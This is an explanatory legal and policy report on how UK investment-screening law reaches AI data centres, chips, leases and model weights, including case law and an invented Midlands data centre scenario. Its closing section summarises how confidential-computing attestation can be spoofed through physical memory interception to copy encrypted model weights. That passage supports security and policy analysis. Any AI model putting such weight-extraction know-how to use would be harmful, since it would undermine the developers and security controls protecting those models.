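Investors can't avoid the ownership thresholds by holding shares indirectly or splitting them up. Under Schedule 1 of the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a fund that owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 30% of an operator, counts as holding the full 30%. If two investors with 15% each coordinate their influence over the operator, each counts as holding 30%.

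The Act covers a foreign company if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people in the UK. The sale of a Californian AI developer with British customers could therefore be a trigger event, even if the buyer and seller were both American.

### Gaining control of an asset

The Act covers three types of asset: land, physical goods, and ideas, information or techniques with economic value. Its examples of the last type include trade secrets, databases, algorithms and software. Land and goods abroad count only if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or with supplying people there. The same condition applies to information wherever it is stored.

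A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest "in, or in relation to," the asset that lets the buyer use it, or direct how others use it, more than before. Using an asset includes altering, selling or destroying it.

This definition has no minimum value or period. Read literally, it makes a company's purchase of a desk a trigger event. The Act exempts individuals who buy things for purposes outside their trade, unless they buy land or certain export-controlled goods, but it has no general exemption for small business purchases. Parliament relied on ministers to ignore harmless deals, so the fact that a reading of the Act would cover too many of them is a weaker reason than usual to reject that reading.

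### Deals that need approval in advance

A buyer must notify the government of a trigger event and wait for approval only when it gains control of a company in a listed area of the economy through shares or votes. Gaining only material influence or buying an asset doesn't create this duty, although ministers could extend it to specified assets by regulations.

Once officials accept a notice, the minister has 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full national security assessment. The government reviewed 1,220 notifications in 2025–26 and cleared 95.6% of them without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It therefore called in about 54.

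A notifiable deal completed without approval is void. In law, the buyer of a data centre company would not have acquired the shares it paid for, so any votes it cast could be challenged. Completing such a deal is also a criminal offence, as Reed Smith's *Key outcomes of the government’s response* warns.

The minister can validate a void deal by approving it afterwards. The minister has six months after learning of the deal to call it in or validate it. Anyone materially affected by the deal being void, such as a bank that financed the purchase, can also apply for validation.

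For other trigger events, the buyer, the seller or the company concerned can notify voluntarily. The main benefit is certainty, since the same 30-day period applies and clearance normally prevents ministers from calling in the deal later.

### The data centre and AI definitions now in force

Ministers set out 17 sensitive areas in regulations, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021). A company falls within an area only if it carries out a listed activity in the UK.

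The data infrastructure definition applies mainly to companies whose infrastructure stores, processes or transmits data for listed public authorities, and to companies that run sites where communications networks connect and exchange traffic. It also covers some contractors with access to this infrastructure. Several of Britain's largest co-location sites host such connections, so a buyer of their operators may already have to notify the government. A company that rents data halls only to private customers and hosts no such exchange would normally fall outside the definition.

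The AI definition starts broadly. It covers technology that enables a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards an objective. But a company counts only if it researches or develops AI for at least one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
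- advanced robotics
- cyber security.

A developer that trains its model to find software flaws would probably count under the last of these, but one whose model only writes advertisements probably wouldn't. A data centre operator or cloud provider doesn't become an AI company under this definition by hosting other companies' models.

The requirement to carry on the activity in the UK is hard to apply to the site west of London. The developer there is based abroad and has no British staff, but it is training its model on chips in Britain. The government could argue that the development is happening where the chips are, while the developer could argue that it happens where the engineers make their decisions. A cautious buyer of the developer would notify the government, because the purchase would be void if notification turned out to be required and the buyer had not done it.

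### The 2025 consultation and its outcome

The government consulted on updating the listed areas between July and October 2025. Its response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), published on 12 March, confirmed that the government would add all third-party-operated data centres and certain cloud and managed service providers. Companies that handle data for government departments would move to a separate list of critical government suppliers.

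Several respondents wanted a threshold to exclude unimportant data centres. The government refused because a threshold could leave out small sites that do critical work, and because one buyer could acquire many sites that were each below it.

The second reason is weaker, because the government's plans for energy companies include a threshold based on combined capacity. The government could have set a similar threshold for data centres, requiring buyers to notify it once their total capacity reached, say, 10 MW. The first reason is harder to rebut, because electrical capacity is a poor guide to what a site holds.

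By contrast, the AI changes partly narrow the notification requirement. The government had proposed covering the development of AI systems that aren't available to consumers, that improve AI's capabilities or that speed up computation. After receiving 25 responses on AI, many from respondents worried about routine business uses, it promised to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems. Companies that only use licensed AI would mostly be exempt. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* reports official estimates that notifications will fall for AI and rise for data infrastructure.

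None of these changes appears to be law yet. The government's announcement, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, says the existing rules continue until new regulations take effect. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary by Dan Spacie for the defence think tank RUSI, says the changes were still waiting for those regulations on 28 September 2026. There is no sign that they have come into force since, and the government has not given a start date.

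### One purchase under the old and new wording

Suppose a foreign investment fund with no existing stake buys 30% of the company that operates the site west of London. The company's customers are all private, and no communications networks exchange traffic at the site.

| | Current wording | Planned wording |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a trigger event? | Yes, the fund passes 25% | Yes, for the same reason |
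| Must the fund notify? | No | Yes, because the company runs a data centre for other organisations |
| What if it completes without approval? | The purchase is valid, but ministers can call it in | The purchase is void |
| Is there a five-year limit on call-in? | Yes | No, if the purchase is void |

The planned wording would have the same effect if the site's capacity were 0.8 MW, below the Bill's threshold for regulation by Ofcom. The government would therefore have to approve the sale of some data centre companies that have no security regulator.

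The structure of the deal would matter more than the size of the site. If the fund bought the building and its equipment instead of shares in the company, it wouldn't have to notify under either version, because the mandatory rules don't cover asset purchases. Ministers could still call in the deal, but they would have to find out about it first. Ministers could close this significant gap in rules meant to cover every third-party data centre by using their existing power to make some asset purchases notifiable.

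A site that an AI developer owns and uses only for itself would probably also not be covered by the data centre wording, since no third party operates it for customers. Anyone buying the developer might instead have to notify under the AI wording.

### When ministers can call in a deal

The call-in power covers every trigger event, including those that nobody had to notify. To use it under Part 1 of the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the minister must reasonably suspect that a trigger event has happened, is in progress or is being contemplated, and that it has created or may create a risk to national security. The Act doesn't define national security. The word "may" makes the test easier to meet, but the minister needs a reason connected with the particular deal and can't call in a purchase merely to protect British jobs.

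Before using the power, the government had to publish a statement of how it expects to use it. The statement sets out three risk factors. Ministers must have regard to it, but it doesn't limit their power.

Target risk concerns what the company or asset does, or what someone could use it for. A hall full of AI chips carries more target risk than an empty warehouse, and a hall running a model for the armed forces carries more still. Acquirer risk concerns the buyer, including its past behaviour, its other holdings and any ties to a hostile state. Stevens & Bolton's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* describes the last factor, control risk, as whether the amount of control the buyer gains creates a danger. A fund with 26% of the votes and no access to the site would normally worry officials less than a sole owner who could replace the site's guards.

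The government normally expects to find all three factors in a deal it calls in, but it doesn't rule out acting on fewer. British buyers are not exempt. RUSI reports that in 2025–26, 52% of call-ins involved buyers associated with the UK, 30% with China and 23% with the United States. The figures add up to more than 100% because a deal can involve several buyers, or a buyer linked to several countries.

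CNI status affects the assessment of target risk, because harm at a CNI site is by definition serious, but it doesn't create a trigger event or a duty to notify. It can also affect the sale of neighbouring land, because the government's statement gives CNI sites as an example of sensitive places where a nearby purchase might cause concern. The list of CNI sites is secret, so a buyer may not know that the land adjoins one.

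### How long ministers have

A minister can call in a completed trigger event within six months of learning of it, but no later than five years after the event. If a fund secretly bought an unlisted data centre company on 1 March 2027 and the minister found out on 1 February 2032, the minister would have only until the end of that month to call it in.

The five-year limit doesn't apply to a notifiable deal that is void for lack of approval. The minister could discover such a deal after eight years and still have six months to act.

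Ministers can call in each trigger event only once, but they can reconsider a decision if false or misleading information materially affected it. If they revoke the decision, they can call in the event again, and neither time limit applies.

The power doesn't cover acquisitions completed before 12 November 2020, as the government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023) explains. Investors who owned British data centres by then can keep them without review unless they acquire something more.

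### Land for a new site

Buying land for a data centre is a trigger event, because land is a qualifying asset and the buyer gains the right to use it. The buyer doesn't have to notify the government. In 2021, Mondaq's *What we need from the Section 3 Statement under the National* predicted that the government would rarely use its powers over land, and mostly when hostile state-backed buyers wanted sensitive sites or land near them.

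Developers often pay for an option on a field and buy it only if they get planning permission and a grid connection. The option may not give them any use of the land yet. It also doesn't necessarily mean that a purchase is "in progress or contemplation", which under the Act depends on all the circumstances, including how likely the developer is to go ahead. An option would be a weak basis for a call-in if the field had no prospect of electricity, but a much stronger one once the developer had planning permission, a grid connection and a tenant.

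### A long lease of a hall

A cloud provider that leases a data hall acquires an interest in land and can use that land, so the lease is a trigger event. A short lease is also a trigger event, although ministers would have less reason to worry about it.

Many co-location customers don't have a lease, only a contract to keep their machines in a space that the operator controls and may be able to change. The Act refers to a right "in relation to" an asset, which is wide enough to include a contractual right to occupy a particular locked hall, although the customer could argue that it is buying a service. It is more doubtful whether the wording covers a right to ten racks somewhere in the building.

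It is also unsettled whether renewing a lease is a trigger event. A tenant that renews on the same terms gets a new right, but that right doesn't necessarily let it use the hall more than before. A new lease that adds a second hall or lets the tenant control the cooling clearly creates a new trigger event.

### Buying chips

AI chips are physical goods, so a company that buys them gains control of an asset. If a finance company buys the chips and leases them to a cloud provider, the arrangement probably involves two trigger events, one when the finance company becomes the owner and one when the provider gains the right to use the chips.

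No one has to notify either event under the present rules. Ministers are unlikely to call in a normal order from a well-known cloud company, but they might do so if a company with links to a foreign army bought several thousand chips for a British site. Under the NSI Act, they would be concerned with who gained control of the chips. If they were worried about the manufacturer, the Bill's supplier powers would be more suitable.

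### A contract for cloud capacity

It is unclear whether renting computing power is a trigger event, and no court appears to have decided the point. The answer probably depends on how far the contract ties the customer to particular machines.

With an ordinary cloud account, the provider chooses which chips run the customer's work and can move it to others at any time. The customer has a right to receive computing, but it is hard to identify an asset it has gained control over. At the site west of London, by contrast, the developer has exclusive use of a fixed set of chips and decides what they compute. This fits the wording of the Act fairly well, because the developer has a right in relation to the chips and as a result can use them.

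Under the Act, being able to use an asset is enough, even without exclusive control. This weakens the developer's best reply, which is that the contract is for a service because the provider still owns, maintains and can switch off the chips. Reading the Act to cover rented chips would also fit its purpose, since a hostile laboratory that rents 10,000 chips for a year can train much the same model as one that buys them.

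Ministers who suspected such a deal could demand a copy of the contract. The Act lets them require information from people in the UK and some abroad, including companies that do business in the UK, if the demand is proportionate to their functions. But they would need to know whom to ask, and cloud contracts are not publicly recorded as land sales are.

### A foreign lender that enforces its security

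Data centres cost so much that their owners usually borrow, and lenders take security over the company's shares, buildings or chips in case the owner can't repay. Most loans and bonds should not require notification or lead to a call-in, according to *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 revisited*, an article from the law firm Slaughter and May. TLT's *National Security and Investment Act an overview for lenders* adds that taking most types of security doesn't require notification, but enforcing it can.

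Under Schedule 1, the rights attached to shares normally still count as the borrower's while a lender holds the shares only as security. If the borrower defaults and the lender becomes entitled to use the votes for its own purposes, the lender may pass the 25% threshold, or a higher one, in a single step. The lender would need approval first if the company is in a listed area. If the lender sells the shares to someone else, the sale can be another trigger event.

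Some forms of security put the shares in the lender's name from the start. These are riskier for the lender, because Schedule 1 leaves the rights attached to the shares with the borrower but doesn't clearly do the same for the shares themselves. A foreign bank lending to a listed company should get advice before using one.

Rights that creditors or an administrator can exercise during certain insolvency proceedings don't count as theirs, so an administrator can use those rights to run a failed data centre company without causing a trigger event. This exception doesn't cover the eventual buyer. A lender that seizes chips or a building, rather than shares, gains control of an asset and doesn't have to notify the government.

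### A licence to model weights

The Act doesn't mention model weights, but they are information with economic value and closely resemble its examples of algorithms and software. If a developer licenses its weights to another company and sends a copy, that company can use them, so there is very probably a trigger event. The weights must have a connection with the UK, such as use by British customers. Training the model on British chips is probably enough too.

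A customer that only sends questions to a hosted model benefits from the weights but can't copy or alter them, and the developer decides which version runs. Ministers would gain little from successfully arguing that the customer is using the weights through the service, because a single customer's access seldom creates the same danger as a copy.

The definition seems odd when applied to open weights, because every company that downloads them under a licence may cause its own trigger event if it uses them in connection with activities in the UK. Reviewing one download would be pointless when anyone else can obtain the same file.

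The Act is more useful when a large company licenses a start-up's model and hires most of its researchers, leaving the start-up's ownership unchanged. The licence is probably a trigger event, though the hiring is not. Stealing the weights is not a trigger event either, because a thief acquires no right or interest in them.

### A foreign owner that expands its site

Suppose a foreign company has owned a 5 MW data centre and the surrounding land since 2019. It now builds a 50 MW hall there for AI. The company already had the right to use the land, so construction gives it no new control and is not a trigger event. Ministers can't review the 2019 purchase either, because it happened before the Act's starting date.

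Ministers could review some of the deals that the expansion requires. Buying an adjoining field, buying the chips and leasing the finished hall to an AI developer would each be a trigger event, although under the lease the developer would be the one gaining control. Calling in the chip purchase might let ministers deal with a risk from the chips, but it would be an indirect way to question the building's ownership.

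The same problem can arise when ministers approve the sale of a small site and the buyer later makes it ten times larger. Growth alone doesn't allow them to call in the original sale again. But they can consider future risks when they review the sale, so an official reviewing a 5 MW data centre should ask how much spare land and grid capacity come with it.

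## What ministers can order after reviewing an acquisition

When a minister calls in a deal, officials have a limited number of working days to establish whether the suspected danger is real. The minister then either clears the deal or makes a final order, which can impose conditions, block the deal or require the buyer to sell what it has already bought.

### The timetable

If the minister calls in a deal during the 30 working days of screening, an assessment period of another 30 working days begins. The minister can add 45 working days to this, and more after that if the buyer agrees in writing.

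Under Part 2 of the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the minister needs stronger grounds as the review goes on. Reasonable suspicion is enough to call in a deal. To extend the review by 45 days, the minister must reasonably believe that the deal has created a risk to national security or would create one. To agree any further extension with the buyer, the minister must be satisfied that the risk more likely than not exists. The buyer might still agree, because the minister could otherwise block the deal immediately.

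Officials can use an information notice to demand documents, or an attendance notice to make someone come and give evidence. Either notice, if given during the assessment period, pauses that period until the recipient complies or the deadline for complying passes. If a data centre operator took three weeks to produce its access records, that could delay the final decision by three weeks.

Suppose the foreign fund from the earlier example wants to buy 30% of the company that runs the site west of London, and the planned rules are in force, so it must wait for approval. Its review might go like this:

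| Working day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The fund submits its notice |
| 11 | Officials accept the notice and screening begins |
| 40 | On the last day of screening, the minister calls in the deal |
| 50 to 59 | An information notice about the fund's investors stops the clock for ten days |
| 79 | The first 30 days of assessment end, and the minister has already extended the period |
| 124 | The extra 45 days end, so the minister must decide unless the fund agrees to more time |

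The whole process takes about 25 weeks, which is typical of deals that end in a final order. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) gives a median for these deals of 122 working days from receipt of the notice, including pauses. Clearance after a call-in is usually faster, taking an average of 24 working days from the call-in, excluding pauses, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026).

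### Interim orders

A buyer that has already completed its purchase could do things during the review that no later order can reverse. For example, if it had bought an AI developer's equipment and a copy of its model, it could immediately send the model's weights abroad.

The minister can make an interim order if it is necessary and proportionate to stop or reverse action that might prejudice the review. The order could forbid the buyer from copying the model weights or moving the chips, and appoint someone to supervise the site. Ashurst's *UK national security and investment control regime* calls these "hold separate" orders because they can also stop a buyer from merging the acquired business into its own.

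Interim and final orders can control what people do abroad only if they are British nationals or residents, British companies or other British bodies, or carry on business in the UK. The minister could not directly control what a foreign parent company did abroad if it did no business in the UK, and would have to rely on orders to its British subsidiary.

### The test for a final order

Before making a final order, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a trigger event has happened or is planned, and that it has created or would create a risk to national security. The minister must also reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate to prevent, remedy or mitigate that risk, and must consider any arguments the parties have submitted.

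The minister must show on the balance of probabilities that a risk exists, but doesn't have to show that harm is likely. If officials estimate a one in twenty chance that a buyer would ever sabotage a data centre, that could still be a real risk, though it might be too small to justify blocking the acquisition.

The risk must also come from the deal. If the site west of London had weak locks before the fund arrived, the minister couldn't use the purchase as grounds for ordering new ones. The locks would become relevant if the purchase gave people the government distrusted a reason to visit.

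### Conditions, blocks and forced sales

An order under the Act can require people to do "particular things" or stop them from doing so, and can appoint someone to carry out or supervise activities. The Act doesn't contain a fixed list of remedies. Kirkland & Ellis' *UK National Security and Investment Act, Update 2026* (2026) reports that ministers have been imposing conditions such as limits on handling data, rules on who sits on the board, new security structures, reports to the government and duties to keep staff and infrastructure in the UK. One order allowed a company to choose research partners only from companies in approved jurisdictions.

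An order covering the fund's 30% stake could keep the fund's staff out of the data halls and stop the operator from telling the fund which customers rent them. It could also require a government-approved director to oversee security. These conditions would let the fund collect its share of the profits while learning little about the AI developer in the building. They would be less effective against a sole owner, who could replace the managers responsible for enforcing them.

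The order can bind any "person, or description of person", not only the buyer, so a minister could put duties on the operator and, in theory, on a tenant. A tenant that had nothing to do with the sale could object strongly that this was disproportionate, especially if an order to the operator would work just as well.

If no conditions would be enough, ministers can prohibit the deal or, if the buyer has already completed it, order a sale. They can also direct the Competition and Markets Authority on how to handle the same merger, so that a competition ruling can't undo a security decision.

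With the Treasury's consent, the government can give loans, guarantees or other financial help to a company affected by a final order. This help is discretionary, but it could keep a data centre running if the order blocked an investor it was relying on. If the help reaches £100 million in a financial year, the minister must report the amount to the House of Commons.

### Penalties

Completing a notifiable deal without approval can lead to up to five years in prison, or a fine of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater, according to Ashurst. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 sets the same maximums for breaking an interim or final order, and allows a further penalty of up to 0.1% of turnover or £200,000 for each day the breach continues. A company with a turnover of £2 billion that broke an order could therefore face a fine of up to £100 million, plus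 up to £2 million a day until it complied.

Ministers have never imposed a penalty for failing to notify. In 2025–26 the government identified 42 possible offences of completing a deal without approval, but only asked the companies to show they had taken steps to prevent a repeat, according to Kirkland & Ellis. This leniency is reasonable when a small firm makes an honest mistake, particularly as the deal is void anyway, but it means nobody knows how the government would punish a deliberate breach.

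### How often ministers use the power

The latest annual report covers the year to 31 March 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| Call-ins | 60, including six deals that nobody had notified |
| Clearances after a call-in | 44 |
| Deals withdrawn after a call-in | 4 |
| Final orders | 9: eight with conditions and one block |

Ministers made nine final orders in 2025–26, down from 17 the year before. Three of the nine involved data infrastructure, the area that covers some data centres. Travers Smith reports that 27% of the deals cleared after a call-in, or about 12, also involved data infrastructure. Roughly one in five data infrastructure reviews that reached a decision therefore ended in a final order, close to the overall rate of one in six.

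AI featured much less. Ministers called in at least one AI deal, since they called in deals in every sensitive area except synthetic biology, but AI isn't among the areas that Clifford Chance lists for the nine final orders. These figures are weak evidence of how worried officials are about AI, because many AI companies also do defence work and one deal can count under several areas.

Buyers linked to China accounted for less than 5% of accepted notifications but 30% of call-ins, or about 18 deals. They were involved in three final orders, so a Chinese link seems to have made a final order only slightly more likely once ministers had called in a deal. The numbers are too small to prove much, but Chinese investors did face the most severe outcomes. They were behind the only deal that ministers blocked that year, which concerned car and battery technology, and another that ministers blocked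 soon afterwards.

### The published cases

No published final order concerns an AI data centre. The government's official list, the Cabinet Office's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), covers several telecoms and network companies, including BT, Vodafone, Truphone and RETN, but it had no AI data centres as of April 2026. The orders that have become known since then don't involve one either.

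Ministers may still have reviewed such a deal. They must publish a notice when they make a final order, but don't have to publish anything about a deal they clear. Any of the dozen or so data infrastructure deals cleared after a call-in in 2025–26 could have involved a data centre full of AI chips.

The sale of Manx Telecom is probably the best guide to what the buyer of an important data centre could expect. The company provides telecoms on the Isle of Man and services to the UK government that support national security. The buyer was a joint venture between CVC DIF, a Dutch-registered infrastructure investor, and Jersey's state-owned telecoms operator, according to Isle of Man Today's *UK government gives final go ahead for sale of Manx Telecom*.

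Ministers can impose conditions on an acquisition even when the buyer does not look hostile. The Cabinet Office's notice *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026) requires Manx Telecom to keep providing certain services to the government for as long as it has a contract to do so. The company must also set up a Cyber Security Group to handle its national security work and appoint a senior executive to oversee it. The only risk identified in the notice is the company's role as a critical supplier. A data centre that hosted AI models for the armed forces could attract similar conditions whoever bought it.

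Airbus received comparable terms in a final order that came into force on 2 December 2026. The order lets it buy Ultra Cyber, a British cyber security company, subject to requirements on security, governance and continued supply to government customers, according to Business Quarter's *Government imposes conditions on Airbus acquisition* (2026).

The most recent block concerned a Chinese company's purchase of TTG Global Solutions, a British communications business, in June 2026. Five months later the Cabinet Office published *Acquisition by Simcomm Science & Technology Co., Limited* (2026), a decision on a different deal, for rights to TTG's intellectual property and know-how for digital mobile radio. Ministers evidently watch for technology that changes hands without the company being sold, which is how a foreign buyer would be most likely to obtain an AI model's weights lawfully.

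### The forced sale of Upp

Upp was a start-up with a £1 billion plan to bring full-fibre broadband to a million premises in the east of England. LetterOne, an investment group based in Luxembourg, bought it in January 2021. LetterOne's ultimate owners were Russian nationals, some of whom later came under sanctions.

The Act wasn't yet in force when LetterOne bought Upp, but the purchase was recent enough for ministers to review it retrospectively. On 19 December 2022, the Business Secretary ordered LetterOne to sell all its shares in Upp. LetterOne sold them to a rival, nexfibre, in September 2023, for a price it considered far below the company's true value, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK court rules no right to fair value compensation*. ISPreview's *Court Rejects L1 Compensation Appeal Over Forced Sale of UK Broadband Network* (2025) adds that Upp's retail customers moved to Virgin Media.

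LetterOne asked the High Court to quash the order and award damages under the Human Rights Act. In *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (2024), the first judgment on a challenge of this kind, the judge dismissed the whole claim and found the order lawful and proportionate.

The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments interfere with property in the public interest if they strike a fair balance with the owner's rights. In *L1T FM Holdings Limited -v- Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), LetterOne argued on appeal that a fair balance required compensation at full market value. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument on 28 November 2025.

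Under the judgment, the owner normally bears the loss if a forced sale raises less than the business is worth. CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation* warns that such losses could be significant. The judgment doesn't mean that ministers could confiscate a company without paying anything, because LetterOne kept the money from the sale.

A forced seller is in a weak position because every bidder knows it has to sell. An owner that had spent £200 million on a data centre and could get only £120 million in a forced sale would probably have to accept the £80 million loss. Good sites with grid connections are scarce, so a data centre might hold its price better than a half-built broadband network. But some of the richest bidders could be foreign, and ministers might want to review their bids too.

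### The FTDI case

On 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act came into force, a company owned by Chinese funds completed its purchase of 80.2% of the shares in Future Technology Devices International (FTDI), a Scottish semiconductor company. Ministers called in the deal almost two years later, and in November 2024 they ordered the buyer to sell the shares.

According to CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*, ministers were concerned that British technology could pass to China and that the owner could use its position to disrupt critical infrastructure in the UK. A minister could raise the same concerns about a sale involving hosted AI compute, where a hostile owner might steal a model or switch off the machines that run it.

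The buyer asked the court to suspend the order while it considered the claim. The judges heard some of the evidence in secret and refused the request in January 2025 (Singh and Chamberlain, 2025, *FTDI Holding Ltd v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*). An owner can't count on keeping its shares until the end of a case, and a later victory would be worth much less if it had already sold them.

In *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the High Court upheld the order after a four-day main hearing in May 2025. One issue was when ministers had become "aware" of the deal, because that starts the six-month period for calling it in. Ministers called it in on 22 November 2023, which was in time only if they had become aware of it no earlier than late May 2023, nearly a year and a half after completion.

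A buyer can't safely assume that the six months have begun just because it has announced its purchase of a data centre in the newspapers.

By 2026, the stake had a new buyer, Willow Vision. Ministers also made a final order on that purchase, as the title of the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026) shows. The sale settled the dispute over the Chinese funds, but the company remained subject to government oversight.

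### How far judges defer to ministers

Both challenges to final orders have failed. Forsters' *2:nil* explains that in both cases the High Court considered the government better placed than judges to assess national security risks. Judges have no intelligence services of their own and are reluctant to overrule a minister's prediction about what a foreign state might do.

An owner can challenge the decision only through judicial review, so it has to show that the decision was unlawful, unfair or irrational, or that it breached human rights. The owner must normally bring the claim within 28 days.

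Judges would be more willing to intervene over mistakes they can identify without assessing the security risk. An owner would have a good case if the minister made a final order after the assessment period had ended or refused to read the owner's arguments, but a poor one if it argued only that the minister had exaggerated the danger from China.

The owner of an AI data centre would therefore do better to negotiate during the review than to sue afterwards. For instance, it could offer to keep its own staff out of the data halls and invite officials to test whether this worked. If the minister still ordered a sale, the owner could at least ask the court why the lesser measure was not enough.

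### Complaints about delay and secrecy

Investors complain most about the wait before the review period starts. Officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notice in 2025–26, up from seven the year before. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act Annual Report 2025-26* links the delay to a broader concern that the system covers too many deals.

The government cleared or called in every accepted deal within the statutory 30 working days. This is its main reply to the complaint but doesn't answer it, because the 30 days begin only on acceptance. The figures can also be slow to appear. In April 2026 a peer asked about the longest and average waits in the year just ended. Answering for the government, Anderson (2026), in *Foreign Investment in UK*, referred to the previous year's report.

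Ministers have since acknowledged the delays and promised to reduce them. The Cabinet Office confirmed in July that they plan to exempt internal reorganisations, in which a company moves a business from one subsidiary to another. Kirkland & Ellis had by then seen signs that notifications were being accepted slightly faster. But the planned rules would also make buyers notify many more data centre deals, so the queue may not get much shorter.

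The other complaint is that investors can't tell what ministers are worried about. The Act doesn't define national security, and a published notice can leave out anything that would harm security or might prejudice a company's commercial interests. Shoosmiths' *National Security & Investment Act (updated)* reports concern that the lack of a definition makes the minister's powers too broad, and the government's reply that a precise one would make it harder to respond to new threats.

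The government is right to leave "national security" undefined, because a list of threats written in 2021 would probably have left out the theft of model weights. It has less excuse for saying so little about its decisions. It could publish anonymous summaries of the data infrastructure deals it cleared after a call-in, including what the buyers changed to get approval. Investors would then know which arrangements can win approval, and hostile buyers would learn little that they couldn't guess.

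### Conditions that outlast the sale

A final order stays in force until it expires under its own terms or the minister revokes it. The minister must keep it under review and must consider a request to change it from anyone who has to comply. But the minister can ignore the request if nothing important has changed since the order was made or last varied. A condition that keeps an investor's staff out of a data hall could therefore last indefinitely.

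Ministers can also vary an order when ownership changes. In 2024, they imposed conditions on the merger of the mobile companies Vodafone and Three. They varied the order in July 2026, when Vodafone bought out its partner's 49% stake, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of CK Hutchison’s 49% stake in Vodafone Three Holdings Limited* (2024).

Ministers can make these orders only if there is a trigger event, such as a sale. For example, two identical 50 MW data centres on the same road might each be owned by a foreign company and full of AI chips. One was sold in 2025, and the minister approved the sale on condition that the control room stayed in Britain. The other has had the same owner since 2015. If both owners now moved their control rooms abroad, only the first would commit an offence under the Act.

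The second owner could still come within the Act if it gained some new form of control, which doesn't always involve buying a business. One order on the official list concerns a company that gained control of an 80 MW battery site by obtaining an electricity generation licence. If the second owner gains no new control, a minister who is worried about the site can't use the Act to inspect it, set conditions or make the owner sell, and would have to find grounds for a direction under the Bill instead.

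## What the powers reach inside one AI data centre

This case is invented. A British company, the operator, owns a 50 MW data centre in the English Midlands. An American cloud provider rents the whole building and has installed 28,800 AI chips in 400 racks of 72. An American developer rents the chips to run a finished model for paying customers, some of them British, and stores the model's weights, which take up two terabytes, on site.

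In this scenario, set at one AI data centre in 2028, someone seems to have stolen model weights, Ofcom carries out a routine inspection, a minister becomes worried about remote management software, and a Gulf investment fund offers to buy 30% of the operator. The scenario assumes that by then the Bill is law in its August 2026 wording, along with the regulations it needs, and that the planned notification rules for data centre companies are in force. Under the law in force in December 2026, ministers could review the purchase and the Information Commission could probably inspect the cloud provider, but Ofcom couldn't inspect the building and ministers couldn't give directions to anyone.

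Courts have never interpreted much of the wording involved. Where a conclusion depends on one reading of it, the word "untested" follows in brackets.

### Why entering the building doesn't give readable weights

An inspector who removed a drive from a rack might be unable to read the model weights on it, because cloud providers normally encrypt stored data. Decrypting the weights requires a key, a secret number usually 256 bits long, which no computer could find by guessing.

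Access to the weights therefore depends more on who holds the key than on who holds the drive. In the simplest arrangement, the cloud provider keeps the key and uses it on the customer's behalf, so the provider could unlock the weights if a government ordered it to. The developer in this case instead keeps its master key on its own hardware in California. When a server in England starts up, it contacts the developer's system there, which can approve or reject the request to unlock the weights. The operator never has the key, and the provider has no stored copy to hand over.

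Encrypting the drives doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. Chips can't calculate with encrypted weights fast enough to run a large model, so they need a readable copy in their memory. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the weights are spread across at least 11 chips. The memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so an inspector who unplugged a server to take it away would erase the readable copy and be left with the encrypted one.

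While a server is powered on, an administrator with full control of it can often read its memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent this. The processor isolates the customer's work in a protected area that the provider's administrators can't read, and encrypts the data travelling to and from the AI chip. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, describing itself and the software it is running. The developer's system in California checks the attestation before it unlocks anything. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has offered these features since its Hopper generation, but customers have to choose to use them.

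Nvidia's GPU confidential computing system is hard for outsiders to check because most of it is proprietary. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Zhongshu Gu and colleagues had to piece together its design from scattered documents and experiments. They found security weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia.

*TEE.fail* described a more practical attack in October 2025. Using equipment they built for less than $1,000, Jalen Chuang and colleagues placed a small device between a server's memory and its circuit board and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same location always produces the same scrambled result, and these repetitions helped the team recover the secret keys used to sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected server look like a protected one. In the invented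 case, the system in California would then unlock the weights for a machine the attacker could read.

The attack requires physical access to the server, which the operator can provide, and administrative control of it, which the cloud provider can provide. A government with both companies' help might therefore be able to copy the weights without the developer's agreement. Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will resist physical attacks of this kind. But regulation 16, the inspection power in the NIS Regulations, allows tests only to check whether a company is meeting its security duties. Breaking a tenant's encryption to copy its model would go far beyond that, though this interpretation is untested.

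### Administrators abroad and switches in England

The provider's engineers manage all 7,200 servers from Seattle. The few technicians on site replace broken parts and have no permission to log in. If an official asked to see a server's settings, nobody in the building could retrieve them, and the request would have to go to the company in the United States. The provider would have good reason to cooperate, since it does business in Britain and could face a large fine, but an American court might order it not to.

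The power supply and network cables are in England, though, and nobody needs a key to switch them off. Cutting the outside connections would lock out the engineers in Seattle along with any thief. The servers might keep running for a while, but if they then lost power, they couldn't reload the model, because that requires authorisation from California over the connections that had been cut.

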